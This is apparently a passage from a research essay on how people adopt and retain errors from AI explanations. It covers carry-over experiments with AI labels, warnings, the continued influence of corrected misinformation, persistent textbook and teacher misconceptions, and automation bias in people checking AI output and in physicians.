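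The AI's labels were wrong in a coherent way, because they fit a rule that a sample is positive if more than about a third of its cells are dark. Someone who learned that rule would be right about all the other types of sample, so the error is structured like a subtle flaw. But the AI never stated the rule or gave any reasons, so people could learn it only from the pattern of labels.

In the first experiment, 169 students classified samples with or without the AI. Those with the AI got an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 people, added a phase in which everyone worked alone. People who had used the AI misclassified 35% of the critical samples while they had its labels and 18% afterwards. The comparison group's error rates were 6% and 5%.

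The third experiment, with 197 people, also varied whether they worked with the AI first or alone first. Those who started with the AI were wrong on 37% of the critical samples with its labels and then on 33% without them. Those who started alone were wrong on 7%, and then on 37% once the AI's labels appeared, even though everyone had learned the correct rule at the start and this group had just applied it successfully to dozens of samples. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether this group would also have kept making the errors without the labels.

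In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025), Vicente, Matute and colleagues repeated the two-phase design with 86 medical students. Students who used the AI were wrong on 35% of the critical samples with it and 26% after it was removed. Students who never had the AI were wrong on 1% in both phases.

One way to compare the experiments is to take the extra errors that people made with the AI, relative to the comparison group, and ask what share of them remained when they worked alone:

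| Experiment | Errors with AI (comparison group) | Errors alone afterwards (comparison group) | Share of extra errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | 35% (6%) | 18% (5%) | 45% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 37% (7%) | 33% (7%) | 87% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% (1%) | 26% (1%) | 74% |

In the third experiment, the comparison group had the AI in the second phase, so both of its figures come from its earlier work, without the AI. The share of extra errors that remained after the AI's help ended varies a good deal, but it was roughly half or more in each case.

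These averages probably combine two groups of people. In the third experiment, error rates after the AI's help ended had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. If everyone had had the same one-in-three chance of misclassifying each of the ten critical samples, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points. Some people must therefore have got most of the critical samples wrong while others got hardly any wrong. That looks more like a false rule adopted by a minority, perhaps around a third, than like occasional slips by everyone, and it is the more worrying pattern for drift.

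Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned a new criterion from the labels, or they may have grown used to not looking closely and needed time to start again. To help decide between these, the phase without the AI included samples with exactly half dark and half light cells, for which the original rule gives no answer and the AI had given no label. Someone who had learned the AI's implicit rule would call these samples positive, while someone who had only stopped looking closely would have no reason to prefer either answer. People who had used the AI called them positive more often than the comparison group did, by 58% to 43% in the second experiment and 74% to 53% in the third. Among the medical students, the figures were 76% and 39%. In the third experiment, errors on the critical samples also didn't fall noticeably during the phase without the AI, as they should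 have if people were gradually recovering their attention.

People also kept some of what the AI got right. On the other types of sample, medical students who had used the AI made almost no errors when they later worked alone, compared with a 2% error rate in the comparison group. The task was so easy that there was little room to improve, so we can't infer from this result how large the benefit would be in harder subjects. But people seem to pick up an AI's correct judgements through the same process as its errors, and if the AI is mostly accurate, the effect of the correct judgements could easily be larger.

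Another laboratory found a similar shift with a different task. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's judgement, and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. Contact with the AI also increased their own bias, whereas people working without it started with a small bias that soon disappeared.

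### Warnings and chatbot design

A sentence of warning may reduce carry-over. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran the tissue task three more times and varied what people read before they began. In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read neither statement. In the other two, some people read a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The error rates on the critical samples were as follows (for the second experiment, they are averages over two versions of the task):

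| Experiment | Message | Errors with AI | Errors alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people) | None | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third (243 people) | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

In every experiment, people who had read about the AI's errors repeated between a third and two-thirds fewer of them afterwards, but the individual comparisons are weaker than this suggests. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly once they were working alone. In the third, Vicente and Matute infer that the warning worked because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned group's error rate was still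 more than twice that of people without the AI, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was not significant. Vicente and Matute therefore make the same mistake about significance thresholds that McShane and colleagues found in AI models. The better argument for warnings is that warned people repeated fewer errors in all three experiments.

Warnings also don't tell people where the errors are. In the first experiment, the students who received no message followed the AI more than the others did, even though they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. In the first two experiments, the warnings made no significant difference to how people classified the ambiguous samples. Warnings may therefore stop some people from repeating an error without stopping them from applying the false rule to new cases.

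Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo who practised equations with a computer tutor. Some pupils read that the tutor could make mistakes, and others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The warned pupils asked for more hints, 1.09 per step against 0.75, but their error rate was about the same. Asking for more hints is an odd response to learning that the tutor may be wrong, and it is not the same as checking what the tutor says. The tutor in fact made no errors, and cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the study can't show whether the warning would have helped them catch a mistake or learn more.

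In another quasi-experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to the chatbot itself. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effect on their learning was mixed. If a chatbot hedges everything, learners can't tell from the hedging which statements to doubt, and those who stop using it also lose its correct explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need some way to stay engaged when they set the chatbot aside.

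Li suggests in the Stevens News release that it might be better to introduce a chatbot later in a course, when students already know the basics. Her finding that people with less prior knowledge lost more supports this. In the third tissue experiment of 2023, however, people who had first mastered the task alone still followed the AI's errors. Those people had learned only one simple rule about colours, whereas a student who has spent weeks on statistics has more knowledge to check an explanation against.

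### From minutes to months

The tissue experiments made carry-over easy to produce by repeating the same AI error up to ten times within a few minutes, and in the second experiment people followed the error more in the second half of the AI phase than in the first. A learner who asks a chatbot about *p*-values may meet the flawed gloss only once or twice. But the gloss states its false rule outright, whereas participants in the tissue task had to infer theirs from labels. No experiment described here both uses an explanation to teach a specific false rule and later tests people, without the AI, on cases where that rule fails. Spitzer and colleagues used false explanations but tested people on ordinary cases, while Vicente and Matute tested people on such cases but used no explanations.

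The medical students never learned whether their answers were right. With feedback, many would presumably have dropped the false rule quickly, because the correct one was simple and they already knew it. How much the lack of feedback matters depends on the subject, since a student pilot's mistake about stalls will probably be discovered much sooner than a researcher's misreading of *p*-values.

Most of the participants were also novices, or worked on tasks where expertise could not help. Spitzer and colleagues chose architectural styles because few people know them, and the tissue task used an invented disease and required no medical knowledge. The results with medical students therefore show that people in medical training can pick up an AI's error, but they don't show that this training fails to protect them in their own field.

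The largest gap in the research is that no published experiment appears to have tested whether people still hold a misconception from a flawed AI explanation even a few days later. Vicente and colleagues call for a test after a "washout period", a stretch of time without the AI.

Two longer studies measured something else. An MIT Media Lab study had people judge whether news items were real or fake over four weeks, sometimes with help from an AI. By the fourth week, they did worse on their own after using the AI than they had at the start, mainly because they missed more of the fake items. This is closer to a loss of skill than to a shared false belief, because the study didn't show that people came to accept any particular falsehood.

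The other study did test particular falsehoods after a delay, but they concerned what people remembered seeing. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent film of a robbery. Some then answered a chatbot's questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as a car when the robbers had come on foot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. These people gave false answers on 36.4% of the planted details immediately afterwards and 36.8% a week later.

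The false memories therefore did not fade, but the chatbot's contribution shrank. Over the same week, false answers in the control group, which had no misleading conversation, rose from 10.8% to 20.4% as people's memory of the film weakened, narrowing the gap between the groups from about 26 points to 16. People who had talked to the chatbot also remained more confident in their false memories than the control group. It is hard to say how far this carries over to explanations, because a false belief about how something works can lead to a wrong prediction each time someone uses it, while nothing in an ordinary week would contradict a false memory of a car in a film.

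## Why misconceptions last in individuals and in professions

For now, evidence on how long misconceptions last has to come from misconceptions that people acquired without AI. In some studies, experimenters tell people a false claim and then retract it. The rest cover beliefs that survive years of schooling or that whole professions pass on.

### A retraction that people remember but don't use

In the best-known experiments on retraction, described in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), students read a booklet of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. One message says that the fire probably began with a short circuit in a closet, and the next says that police have reports of oil paint and gas cylinders in that closet. Further messages mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Then the police investigator reports that the closet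 was empty.

After a ten-minute break on another task, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The researchers counted the answers that still relied on the paint and gas, or on someone's carelessness in storing them. In one version with 81 students, which Johnson and Seifert (1993) report in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, some students also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson. The average numbers of answers were as follows:

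| What the messages reported | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never retracted | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The plain retraction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it afterwards. This is the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps affecting people's reasoning even after they have understood a correction.

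The arson evidence helped because it explained the same things as the paint. Paint and gas account for the smoke, explosions and fumes, and a reader who gives them up has no explanation for them. In another version, the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, where they could not have fed the fire. Most students remembered them, but gave only 1.13 answers on average that relied on them, compared with 3.40 for students who had read that the materials were in the closet and then that they weren't. So the false information influenced people because it explained something, not just because it was easy to remember.

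Correcting the false message sooner didn't help either. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) put the retraction either directly after a false message about paint or several messages later. Students gave an average of 4.0 relevant answers after the immediate retraction and 3.5 after the delayed one, against 1.3 for students who never read about the paint. Those who read the immediate retraction had hardly any time to draw conclusions from the paint beforehand, so they must have drawn most of them after learning that the claim was false.

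The same could happen with the flawed explanations used as examples so far. A teacher who says only that the streams of air above and below a wing needn't meet again removes the student's reason for the faster air on top. Babinsky's account of bending flow supplies another reason, so it should work better as a correction. The *p*-value gloss is harder to replace. Students want to know how likely it is that a significant finding is false, and the gloss gives them 5%. A correct explanation takes away that number without replacing it, because nobody knows how many of the tested hypotheses are true.

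Direct questions can also fail to reveal that a misconception still influences people's reasoning. In the version with the shop, only 13% of the students named the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, though 64.5% relied on them somewhere in their answers. This gap arose partly because the messages also suggested faulty wiring, which many students could name instead. Still, nearly everyone may reject a claim when an exam asks whether it is true, while some of them continue to reason from it.

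### How large the effect is

Corrections usually do more than the plain retraction in the warehouse story, but reviews differ on how much influence the misinformation keeps. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence of *r* = −.05, about a tenth of a standard deviation and barely significant. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 52 samples, found a remaining influence of between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. This tenfold difference suggests that the result depends heavily on which experiments a review includes and how it measures the effect.

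A recent dispute shows how such averages can mislead. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were on average unsuccessful. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) showed that this result came from averaging the belief that corrections removed (counted as positive) with the belief that remained (counted as negative). *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing.

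When Simmons separated the two, corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 standard deviations of influence remained. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined measure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, but they agree that corrections have an effect and estimate it at 0.39. They also found signs that researchers on each side leave weak results unpublished, so both numbers may be too high. Simmons advises against citing even the separate averages, because the studies behind them differ so much. The safest reading is that corrections typically weaken a false belief but leave some of it in place.

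Some of the conditions that weaken corrections would be common with AI explainers. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. *Debunking* adds that misinformation persists more strongly when people have come up with reasons for it themselves, as students do when they work through an explanation and apply it to new examples. A correction works better when it comes from the source of the original claim. A chatbot that corrected its own mistake might therefore be unusually persuasive, but it would first have to detect the mistake.

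### Why a corrected belief keeps its influence

Psychologists have two main accounts of the effect, which can both be true. On the *model-updating* account, readers build a mental model of what happened and do not fully revise it after a retraction, because the revised model would leave part of the event unexplained. On the *retrieval-failure* account, readers store both the false claim and the correction in memory, but the false claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails.

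They make different predictions about when a source's unreliability matters. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died in the water. One source blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and another retracted the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility. Some participants learned how credible the source was just before they read each statement, and others learned it afterwards, but well before the final questions.

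Credibility made a difference only when people learned about it beforehand. They then relied more on an accusation from a credible source and less on one that a credible source had retracted. If the problem were only retrieval, learning about the sources later should also have helped, since people had that information by the time they answered. Hey and colleagues also asked people midway what they thought had happened. Those answers accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's, which fits the model-updating account. However, asking the questions may have led people to think harder about the story than they normally would, and some results fitted neither account.

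The warehouse experiments also suggest that better recall of a correction doesn't guarantee better use of it. Only 75% of the students who read about arson recalled the retraction, compared with 95% of those who read the plain retraction, yet the arson group relied much less on the paint to explain the fire.

For AI explainers, this suggests that a general warning should come before the explanation, as it did in the tissue experiments. Someone who learns months later that a chatbot often got statistics wrong may believe this but still not recheck what the chatbot taught them.

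### False facts and false theories

Misconceptions in science often belong to a larger theory, unlike a planted claim about a warehouse, which is a single fact in a story that doesn't matter to the reader. *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge* (Chi, 2013) distinguishes single false beliefs from flawed mental models, using the circulation of the blood as an example. One single false belief is that all blood vessels have valves (only veins do), and a sentence that contradicts it will usually correct it.

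About half the participants in Chi's studies held a coherent but false model of circulation, in which blood travels in one loop from the heart, which supplies it with oxygen, to the body and back. Blood actually travels in two loops and picks up oxygen in the lungs. Students can use the single-loop model to answer many questions consistently, and they can also fit correct information into it. Those who read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs may assume that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does everywhere else, and so learn a true fact while keeping the false model, without noticing any conflict.

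The psychologists Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer found a similar structure in young children's ideas about the Earth. Some children pictured a flat disc and concluded that people could fall off its edge. Vosniadou argues that these ideas depend on basic assumptions, such as that the ground is flat, and that children use those assumptions to interpret what adults tell them. A false theory is harder to correct than a false fact because it shapes how people understand the evidence against it.

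Even so, many people give up false models. Five of eight students with the single-loop model of circulation acquired the correct one after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves, and 12 of 20 fifth-graders in Vosniadou and Brewer's study thought of the Earth as a sphere. These samples are very small, and a 95% confidence interval for the circulation result runs from about 24% to 91%.

Chi describes a more stubborn kind of misconception, in which people put something in the wrong category. Many students think a thrown ball contains a force that keeps it moving. Telling them that the ball contains no force, or a different one, leaves them thinking of force as something objects can contain. The *p*-value gloss may be a mistake of this kind. A student who hears that the chance of a false finding is 36% rather than 5% has a better number, but may still think a *p*-value is the kind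 of quantity that can measure this chance.

The physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa holds that everyday ideas about physics are a loose collection of pieces rather than a theory, and that people put the pieces together differently in different situations. diSessa's *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm* describes a high-school class that worked out for itself how objects reach the same temperature, using intuitive ideas of a kind others might call obstacles. If diSessa is right, a misconception may be less stable than people's consistent wrong answers suggest, and good teaching can reuse parts of it.

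### Old intuitions beside learned science

Learning the right theory doesn't necessarily erase the wrong one. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Half of the statements had the same answer in intuition and in science, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". The other half had opposite answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which looks false to anyone who watches the sky.

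Across ten fields of science, the students got an average of 84% of the first kind right and 63% of the second, and they took roughly 0.4 seconds longer on the second kind. The delay remained in most fields when the researchers counted only correct answers, which suggests that students who knew the science still had to overrule a conflicting idea. The full 2012 study, as described in an Occidental College news release, found the same pattern with 150 students.

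The gap in accuracy is weaker evidence than the delay. In mechanics, students got only 50% of the counterintuitive statements right, no better than guessing, so many students had probably never learned the science. Some items are also debatable, such as whether depression can make a person sick.

Later studies support the main result. Shtulman and a colleague found that people with an average age of 65 still showed the conflict, more than four decades after they had learned the science. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2023) reports that even biologists are slower to classify plants than animals as living things. It notes that these biologists may seldom think about the question in their work.

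It isn't clear how much this matters for drift. A person who takes half a second longer and then answers correctly does no harm. The old intuition becomes a problem when people are hurried, or when an unfamiliar case doesn't remind them of what they learned. Everyday experience also reinforces these intuitions, since the sun appears to cross the sky every day. It usually wouldn't reinforce an AI's mistake, such as the claim that *p* below 0.05 means a 5% chance of error. A misconception from a chatbot might therefore fade more easily than one from childhood, unless colleagues and textbooks keep repeating it.

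### What shifts a misconception

A refutation text states a misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains what is true. Ordinary textbooks often give only the correct account, which a reader can fit into a false model, as Chi describes. In Schroeder and Kucera's 2022 meta-analysis of experiments, people who read refutation texts scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who read other texts. This gain is useful, but many readers will still keep the misconception. In an experiment by Shtulman and Young with 138 students, teaching that refuted common misconceptions made answers to counterintuitive statements more accurate but no faster, so the old intuitions apparently remained.

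Simple corrections can also wear off. An experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested some people straight after they read false claims and corrections, and others after a delay. After setting other factors aside, the researchers found that the false claims accounted for 43% of the variation in people's answers without the delay and 15% with it. The share for the corrections fell from 49% to 7%. The misinformation therefore weakened over time too, which counts against the third premise for claims that people meet only once.

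Physics teaching offers the best long-term evidence, largely because physicists have a good test. The Force Concept Inventory, published by David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer in 1992, is a multiple-choice test of basic ideas about force and motion. Its current form has 30 questions and requires almost no calculation. The test is called a *concept inventory* because each wrong option matches a misconception that researchers had found in interviews and earlier tests. For example, students might have to identify the forces acting on a ball after someone throws it upwards, with a fading upward force from the hand as one of the options. A student who chooses this option reveals the belief that a moving object contains a force, whereas an ordinary exam question would show only that the student was wrong.

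Teachers give the test at the start and end of a course and often report the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100\% - \text{score before}}$$

In 1998, Richard Hake published results for 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses. Courses that relied on lectures achieved an average of 23% of the possible improvement in scores, compared with 48% for courses in which students regularly discussed problems and got immediate feedback. A class that began at 40% would therefore finish at about 54% after lectures and 69% after interactive teaching. Teachers volunteered these results, and nobody assigned students to courses at random, so keener teachers may explain part of the difference. A larger meta-analysis by Scott Freeman and colleagues in 2014 also found that active teaching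 raised scores on concept inventories, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

The improvement seems to last. Gregory Francis and colleagues retested students from Montana State University up to three years after an interactive course and found they had kept most of what they gained. So a misconception can be corrected even after years of wrong intuition. But the correction took a semester of teaching aimed at known misconceptions, and students still made only about half of the possible improvement.

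### An error in psychology textbooks

A misconception can last in a profession even if individuals could easily unlearn it, as long as newcomers keep learning it. The *p*-value misconception has lasted this way in psychology. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory textbooks, including the best-selling ones in the United States and Canada. Of the 28 that defined or explained statistical significance, 25 (89%) did so incorrectly.

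The mistakes were also nearly all the same. Of the 28 explanations, 24 contained the gloss. A student who read it in one book and checked it in another, chosen at random from the remaining 27, would have found it confirmed 85% of the time.

Teachers would probably not have corrected the mistake. In a German study from 2002 that Cassidy and colleagues cite, Haller and Krauss asked people to judge statements about the meaning of a significant result. Every psychology student made at least one mistake, as did 90% of the research psychologists and 80% of the people who taught statistical methods. A similar study by Oakes in 1986 had found mistakes among 97% of research psychologists. Counting anyone with a single mistake is a strict standard, since someone with a 30% chance of misjudging each of six statements would make at least one mistake 88% of the time. Still, most of the people responsible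 for correcting students had some misunderstanding of their own, though not necessarily the one in the gloss.

Together these findings suggest a cycle in which students learn the error from a textbook, some become lecturers, and a few of those write the next textbook. Cassidy and colleagues say that students with the wrong definition may be "accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy". Nobody has followed individual people around this cycle, though, and the textbooks may agree for other reasons. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that textbook writers may have drawn on similar sources, or that the gloss is a tempting way to explain a hard idea to beginners. Correcting a few influential books could stop the error if writers copy it, but it will return after each correction if they keep reinventing it. AI models could also either copy the error or reinvent it.

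Critics were warning psychologists about misread significance tests by 1960, and the American Psychological Association set up a task force in 1996. Most of this criticism was aimed at researchers, and Cassidy and colleagues conclude that it hasn't reached the people who write introductory textbooks. The error also causes little trouble in daily work. A psychologist who believes the incorrect definition labels the same results significant as one who doesn't, and neither later learns that a particular finding had a 36% chance of being false. A student who gives the textbook's definition in an exam may get full marks.

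A correction may need only a small change. Cassidy and colleagues note that many of the passages would improve substantially if authors stated that the test starts by assuming there is no effect, and removed whatever contradicts this. Authors could instead omit significance and leave it for the first statistics course.

### Teachers and learning styles

Many teachers have a similar misconception, that pupils learn better when lessons match their preferred style, such as pictures for "visual" learners and talk for "auditory" ones. In a 2012 survey by Sanne Dekker and colleagues, 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers believed this. People do have preferences, but reviews since 2004 have found no good evidence that matching lessons to them improves learning.

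Newton and Salvi (2020) reviewed 37 surveys of more than 15,000 educators in 18 countries, conducted between 2009 and early 2020. On average, 89% believed in matching teaching to students' learning styles, and the share showed no sign of falling over the period, even though the evidence against matching was well publicized. Among trainee teachers the share was 95%, so new teachers were no better informed. Because the surveys used different questions in different countries, a small decline is hard to rule out.

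In the few studies that tried to teach educators about the evidence on learning styles, belief in them fell by roughly half. This suggests the misconception lasts in the profession mainly because most teachers never receive an effective correction, and less because they resist one. The error is also hard for teachers to discover themselves. A teacher who adds pictures to a lesson may well see pupils do better, since pictures often help everyone, and will take this as support for learning styles.

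Physics teachers had an advantage here because they could use the Force Concept Inventory to see the problem in their own classrooms. A general report that students misunderstand force would have been easier to ignore. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, changed his teaching after finding that students who could solve standard problems did badly on simple conceptual questions.

### The comparison with existing sources

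These examples also support an objection to the worry about AI. All of these errors became entrenched without AI, so the presence of errors in AI explanations is little reason for worry by itself. The worry should depend on whether AI explanations contain more errors, or longer-lasting ones, than the sources they replace.

AI probably does better than the textbooks on the *p*-value gloss. A student who asked a chatbot instead of opening one of the 28 textbooks would be better off unless the chatbot gave the gloss more than 86% of the time, and recent models reject most false statements about significance when asked about them directly. AI compares less well in subjects where the textbooks are right. A physiology textbook describes the two loops of the circulation correctly, so a systematic error in AI explanations of the heart would leave students worse off.

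The objection therefore applies mostly to the fifth premise, that misconceptions spread faster than people correct them. It does not weaken the third premise, because these misconceptions lasted for reasons that do not depend on their human origin. A false explanation is likely to last if it accounts for something people want to understand, nothing simple can replace it, and acting on it causes no visible failure. Many errors meet none of these conditions and presumably disappear. The two professional examples are also a biased sample, since researchers study the errors that survived and rarely those that died out.

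A developer can correct an AI model's answer for all its users within months, while a textbook publisher may take years to bring out a new edition. But only people who ask again see the new answer. Those who learned the old one aren't told it was wrong, so they don't get even the plain retraction that the students in the warehouse experiment read but failed to use.

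## Automation bias and why users miss subtle errors

The fourth premise is that people mostly don't notice the flaw when they read a false explanation, and that colleagues and other ordinary checks miss it too. If readers did notice, they could stop the explanation from spreading. Most of the evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. This research began with aircraft and other monitoring systems, long before chatbots.

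Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right, while others monitored the instruments without it. When the aid failed to report an event, participants who had it were more likely to miss the event than those who didn't. They also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable gauges showed something else.

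A flawed explanation can cause errors of commission and omission at once. A student pilot who reads the equal-transit account of lift may accept that the two streams of air have to meet again, which is an error of commission. The student may also never ask about the angle of the wing, because the explanation doesn't mention it. This omission is harder to correct because the student has no false statement to look up.

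### Which errors people catch

In one of the largest recent experiments, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves. Each screen showed the table, the AI's figure and the rules for deciding whether a figure was correct. Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

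| Error in the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that didn't meet the stated rules | 31% |

People can catch a mistyped or misplaced number by comparing it with the table, but they can catch a broken rule only by understanding what the number means. Participants caught 31% of the broken rules, fewer than they would have caught by tossing a coin to decide whether each figure was correct. They spent about the same time on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so most of them probably didn't sense that anything was odd. The 31% comes from very few tables, and one unusually confusing table could account for much of the low rate. But catching a subtle flaw in an explanation also takes understanding, and a reader who wants to check it seldom has the rules on the same page.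 The low rate also fits the chatbot experiment in which learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

### Why people don't check

Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, and these participants rejected fewer figures than the others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks by more than 100 experts, cites this as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correction takes extra effort. That is accurate, but it leaves out that the same participants also rejected fewer *correct* figures. The extra work didn't make their judgements worse overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

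Past reliability may also make people less careful, though the evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people's early experiences with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all correct or all incorrect, and found no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. Three figures may be too few to change an attitude formed over years. In the same experiment, people who had expressed a more favourable view of AI a week earlier missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures. The HBS AI Institute describes a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of varying quality, and concludes that the joint performance of people and AI may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy.

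Rare errors give people less reason to check. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate human checking as AI systems become more reliable. The same holds for one person reading an explanation. Suppose that a flaw is present with probability $p$, that a check finds it with probability $q$, that finding it prevents a loss $L$, and that checking costs $c$. Then checking is worthwhile only if

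$$p\,q\,L > c$$

If 7% of explanations are flawed, the rate in the Munich statistics exam, a five-minute check that finds 31% of flaws is worthwhile only when a flaw would set the reader back at least four hours or so. If 1% are flawed, the flaw would have to set them back about 27 hours. Few flaws do that much harm to a learner, and the harm often falls on someone else, such as a patient. So a person who doesn't check may be acting sensibly, and telling people to be more careful won't change the calculation.

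Better AI can leave people with fewer errors even if they stop checking its explanations. Suppose everyone checked and caught 82% of flaws when 7% of explanations were flawed, then stopped checking entirely when that rate fell to 1%. The share of explanations with an uncaught flaw would still fall, from 1.3% to 1%. With a 31% catch rate, it would fall from 4.8% to 1%. But nobody would be looking for the remaining flaws, so a systematic one could persist for a long time.

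### Physicians with wrong advice

Physicians have more knowledge to check an AI against, and several experiments have tested whether this is enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on health care innovation, the physicians had all been trained to use AI, and each diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions and were free to reject them. Half the physicians got error-free suggestions, and the researchers inserted errors into the other half's suggestions for three of the six cases.

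Physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those whose suggestions included errors scored 73.3%. The reported effect was 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment, since the raw gap is 11.6. If the suggestions for the other three cases helped both groups equally, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice the average gap across all cases.

Both groups in the trial had the AI, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. The trial therefore doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none, although *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the Saudi university KAUST, describes the gap as a drop relative to "unassisted physicians". A simulation with 223 health professionals included that comparison, and wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below its unaided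 level, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how far experience helps. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

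| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, so you couldn't tell from those results alone which radiologists depended on it most. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The sample was small, though, and an AI product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long.

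Physicians can also rely on a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which wasn't a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently didn't benefit from it as much as they could have.

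### What explanations add

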